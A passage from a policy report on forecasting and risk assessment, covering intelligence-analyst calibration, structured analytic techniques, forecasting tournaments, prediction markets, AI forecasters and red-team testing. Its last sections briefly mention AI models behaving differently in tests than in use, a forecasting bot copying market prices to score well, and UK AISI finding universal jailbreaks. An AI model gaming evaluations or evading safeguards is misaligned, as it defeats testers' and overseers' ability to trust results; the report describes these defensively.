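Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. Events that the analysts judged likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones, and it was larger for forecasts that mattered more to policy. This pattern is unusual because people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers, especially on the most important questions. The analysts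 were not simply hedging, since they gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

An organisation that knows its forecasts are too timid can correct them afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one, and a controls how far the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version that kept to the analysts' own scale, with 75% becoming 90% and 90% becoming 100%, reduced it to 4.6.

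These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they tested the method. The simpler version also turns "almost certain" into certainty, so officials would have no reason to prepare for the exceptions.

### Were the questions easy?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, called the comparison with Tetlock's experts one of apples and oranges. Many of the experts' forecasts had covered five years or more, and the experts had made them anonymously, with nothing at stake. In the Canadian set, 59% of the forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. The best teams in a US-funded forecasting tournament had achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods.

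Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that more than half the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. The study's experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the outcomes were known, when any result tends to look more predictable. A correct "no" doesn't prove that a danger was small. If Chinese and Japanese ships avoid a fatal clash until the deadline, an analyst who gave a clash a high probability scores badly, even if one nervous officer could have started it. The Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, although Tetlock and Mellers noted that the public would not praise an analyst who missed World War III, even if that was the analyst's only mistake.

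A larger follow-up by the Canadian researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), tested whether easy topics explained the result. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 had wording clear enough to convert into numbers and score. The analysts' calibration and discrimination were again very good, and they were again underconfident. They did as well on key judgements, the main conclusions of a report, as on other forecasts, although they should have done worse on them if they had done well only on easy topics. They were also worse at discriminating among events they were nearly sure about, with probabilities of 5% or less or 95% or more, than among less certain ones, the opposite of what easy topics would predict.

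That is good evidence that the analysts had skill, but it doesn't make the comparison with Tetlock's experts valid. Both tests compare some Canadian forecasts with others, so they can't show whether the questions as a whole were easier than Tetlock's. To find that out, researchers would have to give both groups the same questions at the same time.

The follow-up also found that 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were too imprecise to code. The analysts still did far better than various guessing strategies when all of these forecasts were given a probability of 50%. But an official learns very little from reading that something "could" happen, however skilled the analyst is.

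Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and added new analyses. They found that forecasts lose substantial accuracy when readers rely on their own understanding of the verbal terms, and recommended putting numbers in the reports. The good Canadian scores therefore measure the accuracy of what the analysts meant, which may be more accurate than what ministers understood.

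### What these forecasts leave out

The Canadian forecasts were about geopolitics, mostly over the following few months, so they did not test whether analysts can foresee what a new technology will make possible in ten or twenty years. An analyst who predicts that a hostile government will survive until the summer can draw on its past behaviour and many similar cases, but there is no comparable evidence for predicting the first attack with an engineered pathogen.

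Intelligence agencies write about new technology. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has sections on AI and quantum computing, although it focuses mainly on threats over the next year. The Canadian results are more relevant to these near-term warnings than to a 30-year estimate of catastrophic risk. The original study also left out conditional forecasts, which include some of the judgements that would help a minister choose between policies.

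Evidence from the United States is thinner and less encouraging. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many analysts opposed scoring forecasts at all. Some said it was impossible because forecasts are vaguely worded and warnings can prompt action that prevents the predicted event. Others said a warning can be useful even if it turns out wrong. Lehner and colleagues answered that experts who only review their own work tend to overrate it. To score vague forecasts, they had several readers estimate the probability each phrase implied, and had experts who had not seen the forecasts judge what had happened. Across 144 events, the implied probabilities were off by about ten points on average. Of 34 events the readers put at about 80%, 28 happened. However, only two of the ten reports were National Intelligence Estimates,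 and the rest came from the private publishers Jane's and Stratfor.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) summarises two other American studies that found more errors. Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts on various subjects were poorly calibrated, overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others. Proliferation is probably the closest of these subjects to emerging technology, because analysts have to judge both what a country can build and what it intends to do.

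### Overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* mainly reports Jeffrey Friedman's surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries, all NATO members or partners. The officials were attending four defence colleges, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman collected 63,130 answers.

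When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The results were similar when they used words instead of numbers, and no better when they made forecasts.

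The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions the sums averaged 110%. An assessor who asks only "how likely is an AI-assisted attack?" may therefore get a higher figure than one who also asks how likely it is that no such attack will happen.

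Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, a short explanation of how overconfident earlier classes had been, which they read in about two minutes. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This was a real gain for so little effort, although nobody tested whether it lasted, and the officials would still have scored better by answering 50% every time.

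The surveys are compatible with the Canadian results because the tasks were different. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, often on subjects outside their work, and nothing depended on their answers. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, chose what to forecast and had to persuade a manager. A government that asks officials for percentages during a workshop will probably get results closer to Friedman's, while a specialist office with a review process has a better chance of matching the Canadian results.

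The two studies suggest opposite corrections, and the wrong one would make forecasts less accurate. The simpler Canadian method turns 90% into 100%, while Friedman advises officials to treat a statement they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%. For the statements his officials put at 90%, the expected Brier score is 0.35. The Canadian correction would worsen it to 0.43, and Friedman's would improve it to 0.25. Mandel and Barnes therefore advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the Canadian correction.

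Careful review doesn't always prevent overconfidence. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes Iraq was importing, which analysts concluded were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Other evidence suggested, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that concentrating on a single question, whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons, may have made analysts too ready to answer yes. He recommends dividing the probability among several explanations instead.

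The Canadian study would not have scored this judgement, which explained what Iraq was already doing rather than forecasting what it would do. Many assessments of new technology need the same kind of judgement, such as whether a laboratory's purchases are for vaccines or weapons.

The effect of review also depends on what managers reward. Review may make analysts more careful if being wrong hurts their careers, but it will make them less careful if unwelcome conclusions hurt their careers more. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that US analysts are learning to keep quiet from recent firings and withdrawn security clearances.

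### Tests of structured analytic techniques

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistakes over Iraq, reformers wanted analysts to use methods that would keep them from settling on one explanation too early. A 2004 US law required these methods, known as structured analytic techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. One of the best-known techniques is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

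An analyst using ACH lists the possible explanations as the columns of a table and the evidence as the rows. In each cell, she rates how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that doesn't help tell the explanations apart, then adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

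Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. Explanation B has one piece weakly for it, one weakly against it and three neutral, so it ranks higher with a score of −1. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the new evidence.

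Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned some to be trained in ACH and use it, and let the rest work however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities for the four tribes, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

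The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 points on average and the other group's by 21. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the plausible effect of ACH ranged from making estimates 2 points better to making them 11 points worse, so a large benefit is unlikely. The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were useful evidence, but this did not make its probabilities more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed the experiment further in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* and found that the ACH group was less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population.

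Both groups did badly. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. Listing several explanations, as Friedman recommends, may therefore help only if analysts also make the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone who gave each tribe 25% would have been off by just 13.5 points. When analysts extract so little from the evidence, an experiment is less likely to detect a difference between methods.

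Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four answers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9, a total cut of 61%. Part of this gain did not depend on the analysts' judgment, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random answers.

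A tidy puzzle is an imperfect test of ACH because analysts working on real cases may face deception and have to think of the possible explanations themselves. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, made the task more realistic by varying the reliability of the sources. Their 227 participants gave no more consistent probabilities with ACH than without it. Across six experiments by various researchers, ACH has brought little or no overall improvement in judgement.

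Agencies still teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), partly because the idea sounds sensible and many people assume that an imperfect method must be better than none. A US government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" for handling large amounts of information but cites no evidence. ACH also suits the way agencies check their work, because a manager can see at once whether an analyst filled in the table but may have to wait a year to learn whether the forecast was right. In Policy Options, Mandel contrasts this accountability for process with accountability for results, which the Canadian office could practise because it recorded its forecasts as numbers and checked what happened.

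A completed table can still help a reviewer see which explanations the analyst considered and which evidence she relied on. This is a reason to keep the table as a record of her reasoning, but not to trust the final probability more.

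## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments require everyone to answer precisely worded questions with a number. This avoids the problem found among Canadian analysts, who left 44% of their forecasts too vague to code. Prediction markets get their numbers from trading. The US government paid for the largest test of these methods, which produced unusually accurate forecasts of world events, but its intelligence agencies made little use of them. Even the most accurate forecasters have been badly wrong about the progress of AI.

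### How a tournament turns a crowd into a forecast

Organisers need questions with a deadline and a clear test. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research by the think tank fp21, contrasts asking whether the war in Ukraine would kill more than 100,000 people in 2024 with asking what would happen in the war. Only the first question can be scored. But precise wording can exclude violence that a minister would care about. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give a fictional question about a "lethal confrontation" between two groups, defined as at least 100 deaths in one week with at least ten on each side. Under that definition, fighting that killed 90 people a week for a year would count as a "no".

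Forecasters can change their answers until a question closes, and many tournaments score the answer that stood on each day. Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the event happens at the end. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% after 20 days gets an average Brier score of 0.058, while one who waits 60 days gets a worse score of 0.154. Daily scoring therefore rewards people who follow the news and update early.

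Training improves accuracy a little. It teaches people to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and then adjust for what is different this time. fp21 cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate. The Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) reports a gain of about 14% from an hour's training, which is probably the same result expressed as a ratio (41/36).

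Teams usually forecast better than individuals, as long as everyone contributes. According to fp21, the advantage disappears if a leader makes the decisions, and one overconfident member can mislead the whole group. Forecasters also do better when they expect organisers to judge their accuracy rather than how well they followed a process.

The last step is to pool the answers. A plain average treats everyone alike, so organisers can give more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. They may also sharpen the result by pushing it away from 50%. To see why, suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds:

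(0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, or about 93%

The formula that corrected the cautious Canadian forecasts, fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ), gives the same answer, about 93%, when f is 0.7 and a is 3. If all three people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%, and a should be 1. In practice the evidence partly overlaps, so organisers estimate a from earlier questions. Teammates who have talked to each other share more evidence, so their average needs less sharpening.

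### How a market arrives at a price

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay one point if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the usual design, a continuous double auction, a trader needs somebody else to take the other side. That is a problem on an obscure question with a dozen participants. The alternative is a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of "yes" as people buy it:

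price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A purchase costs the amount by which it increases b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of yes and no shares sold so far and b controls how slowly the price moves.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50%. A trader who believes the chance is 75% can buy 110 yes shares for 69 points, which moves the price to 75%. She expects a payout of 82 points and a profit of 13. If she kept buying until the price reached 90%, she would pay a total of 161 points for an expected payout of 165, and her expected profit would fall to 4. She therefore does best to stop when the price matches her belief. The organiser's loss cannot exceed b ln 2, which is 69 points here.

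*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reported the first large experiment to compare two market designs directly. In this randomised experiment, with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, the design with an automatic trader produced more accurate prices. Another experiment, which fp21 summarises, found that markets did better than team forecasts at the start of short questions but worse on longer ones. Real money makes markets slightly more accurate on average than play money, but it also gives people a reason to manipulate prices or trade on inside information.

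### The American tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament that made these methods well known. Five research teams recruited volunteers and submitted daily probabilities. Over four years they faced about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Most questions stayed open for between a month and a year. IARPA's benchmark was the simple average of a control group's forecasts, and it wanted teams to beat that by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth.

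The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, beat the benchmark by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat the other teams by wide margins, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues later estimated what had caused the lead. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave the project an advantage of roughly 10% over the other teams. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or markets improved it by about another 10% compared with working alone. Better methods of combining forecasts added about 35% over a simple average. The training and teamwork figures are the most reliable causal estimates because the project randomly assigned people to those conditions. Each year it also put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. Most of these original superforecasters stayed near the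 top the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that a prediction market made up of the project's amateur volunteers did about as well as the intelligence analysts' own market, which is remarkable because only the analysts had access to secret information. Press reports said that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by 30%, but that comparison was not quite fair because it set the project's best pooled forecasts against prices on the analysts' market. Much of the 30% therefore reflects better pooling.

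### Market prices against written reports

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market was a play-money exchange for analysts on a classified network. It had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom took part regularly. Stastny and Lehner compared its prices with 41 intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, each written jointly by leading analysts from several agencies. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market.

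The reports expressed likelihood in words instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probability that each report implied. One to four of them handled each question. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and the analysts' interpretations of the reports were 42 points away.

Later news doesn't seem to explain the market's lead. The questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but the lead shrank as the delay grew, from 17 points for the shortest delays to 2 for the longest. The readers also gave a second interpretation that took recent events into account, which only reduced the error to 39 points.

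Neither method was well calibrated. Of the 29 events to which the reports seemed to give a chance of around 30%, one happened. The market priced 15 events at around 70%, and four happened. The market did better than the reports, but only slightly better than someone who knew that 18 of the 99 events would occur and gave each one an 18% chance. That person would have had a Brier score of 0.15 (lower is better), compared with about 0.14 for the market when its prices are rounded to the middle of each band.

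Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had not really measured the reports. The readers gave their own forecast of each event first and then tried to set it aside while they interpreted the report. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of numbers. Readers who forecast well also produced accurate interpretations, with an almost perfect correlation of 0.98 across the five. He also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had left out, counting a question once for each reader:

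| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading it | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report alone | 0.252 |

Individual readers matched the market without help from a crowd, as the gap between the top two rows of the table could be chance. Traders had other advantages. They chose their questions, whereas analysts who write reports are usually assigned their topics. They also decided when to answer and learned how they had scored.

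Mandel's criticism defeats the claim that the market beat the analysts who wrote the reports, because nobody asked the analysts what they believed. It is a weaker defense of the reports themselves, because officials have to interpret them as the five readers did, and on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, those interpretations differed by 50 points or more. To settle whether markets beat analysts, the agencies would have to do as Mandel proposes and ask both for probabilities on the same questions.

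### Long-range questions about technology

IARPA's questions closed within months and seldom concerned technology. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the first section, included questions about events as late as 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages, working first alone and then in groups that exchanged arguments. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

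By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, several of them about AI. For four of these, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
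| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But the same general improvement in AI models contributed to all four. If they are treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by only between two to one and four to one.

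The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, partly because of green technology. Both groups were too optimistic about it, the experts more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had also forecast faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where they were right, so a ministry could not have done well by always believing whichever group expected more change.

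The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat a forecast of no change but not enough to beat the trend. An assessor should therefore pool the forecasts and also publish the trend line, so that readers can see where the experts depart from it and ask why.

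The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The results do not settle this disagreement. Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, perhaps because it reflects a skill that has little to do with judging an unprecedented technology.

Other forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

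Since the olympiad, AI has moved from contest problems with known answers to important open problems in mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* is by a forecaster who made predictions for the year in January. By early March, he found that his forecast of how long a software task AI could handle was clearly too conservative. By August, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, he judged that he had probably also been wrong to predict that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The next large batch of questions from the persuasion tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

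### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make the forecasts themselves. The best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that puts the same live questions to a team of its top human forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so a bot can't have seen them in its training data. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the humans' lead in each season:

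| Season | Humans' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the humans typically gave the outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the bots did. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. In summer 2026, individual humans still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Pooling more bots did not help. A team of all 274 trailed the humans by 12 points, so the result depended heavily on which bots the organisers included.

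In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute had earlier extrapolated that they would reach parity in November. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported the first win by an AI in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. Such contests somewhat favour bots, because bots can answer every question early and update constantly.

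ForecastBench gives weaker evidence of parity than the Metaculus series. Its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they answered many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment grew out of the winning IARPA team and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

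Another problem is that systems can copy market prices. Half of each overall score comes from questions that also trade on prediction markets or forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* explains that the benchmark measures the difficulty of such a question by the error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A system that submitted that price would match this standard without forecasting. It would be of no use to a government, because it would add nothing to existing market prices and would have nothing to copy on questions without a market.

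Earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters rested mostly on back-tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews eleven analyses by Metaculus, questions the reliability of back-tests because search results can leak the outcome. It also notes that human forecasters use AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Human forecasters in the latest contests therefore probably had help from AI, so comparing them with AI systems may understate how much AI contributes.

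A forecaster's high rank doesn't mean that each of its probabilities is reliable. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains that an overconfident forecaster can still earn a good Brier score by distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. An agency that weighs a 3% risk against the cost of preventing it needs the 3% to be accurate. In the simulated city-building game, every AI model overestimated the probability of rare events, and the live contests contain too few catastrophes to show whether newer models do the same.

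### What governments did with the forecasts

In 2003, long before the tournament, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a prediction market on events in the Middle East, called the Policy Analysis Market. It cancelled the project a day later, after senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

The intelligence community ran its own prediction market from 2010 to 2020, with questions on events such as elections, conflicts and weapons tests. fp21 cites a follow-up review of IARPA's tournament that found virtually no evidence that even the most accurate forecasts had been used in intelligence products. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security officials to find out why the agencies had not adopted crowd forecasts. The officials blamed bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities and ignorance of what the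 platforms could do.

A weakness of prediction markets is that their prices come without explanations, and Stastny and Lehner found evidence that explanations matter. In 37 cases, readers of an intelligence report moved their forecast away from the one the report seemed to imply. One reader started at 60%, took the report to mean 75% and then dropped to 25%. The change made the reader more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases. These readers had learned something from the analysis that the report's conclusion did not reflect and that they would not have learned from a price alone.

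de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks AI could make up for the fact that a probability alone is a poor guide to a decision. Decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, and putting all those linked questions to a human panel is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but he had argued a year earlier that such systems could not match the best humans, so he is at least willing to change his mind. Officials would still have to write questions about choices they face, such as how much the risk of a cyberattack would fall if they adopted a given rule.

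IARPA followed its tournament with two programmes, one that combined human and machine forecasts and another on counterfactual forecasts, which concern what would have happened under different conditions. Both have ended. A public American platform has lasted longer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened it in 2020 as Foretell, with questions about AI, computer chips and other technology, some tied to longer-term scenarios. It later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where it is called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In July 2026 it was one of the sources of ForecastBench's questions.

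Britain opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials, in April 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The government has published little about how accurate the forecasts were or whether ministers acted on them.

In 2023 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested to DARPA a more direct use of forecasts. Before the agency funds a technology, forecasters would estimate the chance that an adversary could steal, copy or misuse it within a set period. DARPA would use the estimates to decide whether to go ahead and which technologies to develop first. The think tank also noted that programme managers, if they made the estimates, may feel pressure to play down the risks of their own projects.

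## Red teams and government testing of AI models

Red teams find out whether an attack would work by trying it, rather than estimating as forecasters do. A government can order a test at any time instead of waiting for events, and the people who run a system can often fix the weaknesses that testers find. Tests of US airport screening in 2015 prompted changes within months. Governments now test AI models too, which is harder because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

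### Three activities that share a name

Some red teams attack a real system, such as a computer network or an airport checkpoint, with permission from someone in charge. When they get in, they should describe how in enough detail for the owner to reproduce it. If they make many attempts, they can also report the share that succeeded.

In other red teams, analysts argue the adversary's case on paper or in a tabletop exercise. They produce an argument rather than a success rate. The argument may be wrong, but it is useful if it reveals an option or assumption that the original analysts missed. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to its intelligence on Soviet forces and asked for a competing estimate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. Its members were known for a dark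 view of Soviet intentions, so their alarm was weak evidence of danger.

Testers try to make an AI model do something harmful or difficult. A result might be a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards, or a hacking task that the model completes. A result means little unless the testers also report which version they tested, what tools it had, whether its safety filters were on and how many attempts they made. A model that refuses a request with its filters on may comply when they are off. Researchers have also used red teams to study whether AI helps people plan biological attacks.

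### What a failed attack proves

A single success proves that a weakness exists, but even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a system is secure. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that leaves at least a 5% chance of n straight failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system withstands all 30 attacks in a test, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 9.5%, so about one attack in ten could still succeed. Real attackers can often try again, so a small success rate per attempt understates the danger.

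| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with ten tries succeeds, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The bound is too low if the attempts resemble each other. Thirty repetitions of one trick are closer to one test than to 30, and they provide no evidence about tricks the testers didn't think of.

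A red team measures the share of attempted attacks that succeed, not how often real attackers will try. If testers beat a system 90% of the time but a real attacker tries only once in 50 years, the government should expect 0.018 successful attacks a year. If testers beat another system only 10% of the time but criminals try ten times a year, it should expect one successful attack a year. A ministry therefore needs intelligence or crime data as well as test results to decide which system to protect first.

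### The airport screening tests of 2015

John Roth, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, audits the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. In 2015 his staff tried to carry mock explosives and weapons through checkpoints. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they did this at eight airports. The full results were secret, but ABC News obtained figures showing that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January’s Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015) reported a failure rate of 95%.

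Seventy tests were plenty for this purpose. If they were a fair sample, the true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99%, and any rate in that range would justify urgent action. Showing that a system is safe takes far more tests than showing that it is failing badly.

The testers tested each checkpoint as a whole system under real-world conditions, instead of checking the scanners and staff separately. emptywheel's *TSA Security Still Not Secure* quotes Roth blaming technology, procedures and human error, and saying, "We found layers of security simply missing." The tests showed officials how bad the overall problem was, but officials also needed to know the cause of each failure, because better scanners would not help if screeners ignored the alarms.

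Roth (2015) told Congress that the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned the TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary test results. The government reassigned the agency's acting head. Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts to Protect Air Passengers* reports that the tests contributed to more than two dozen corrective actions, and that the TSA cut back its use of faster lanes with lighter screening. The tests found a measurable gap that the TSA was clearly responsible for closing, and they supported decisions that made sense whatever the chance of a bombing.

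But the TSA already knew about the problem, because its own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The inspector general had also found significant weaknesses in 2011, in broader tests of an earlier generation of body scanners. The leak probably made the difference in 2015, because it made inaction embarrassing. A finding can be fully actionable and still have no effect until someone outside the agency learns of it.

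Later tests showed some improvement at best. When the inspector general's staff tested checkpoints again in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. If both leaked figures are right, screeners went from catching about one test item in 25 to about one in five, a large relative gain. The comparison is rough because the testers may have used different items and airports. Despite the failure rates, no bomber destroyed an airliner leaving a US airport in those years, presumably because very few people tried.

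### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, has tested AI models since November 2023. It assesses how much the models could help a hacker or someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they could act outside human control. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

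The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was UK AISI's first public analysis of trends in frontier AI. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time in 2025, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In every system it tested, the institute also found "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting round a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

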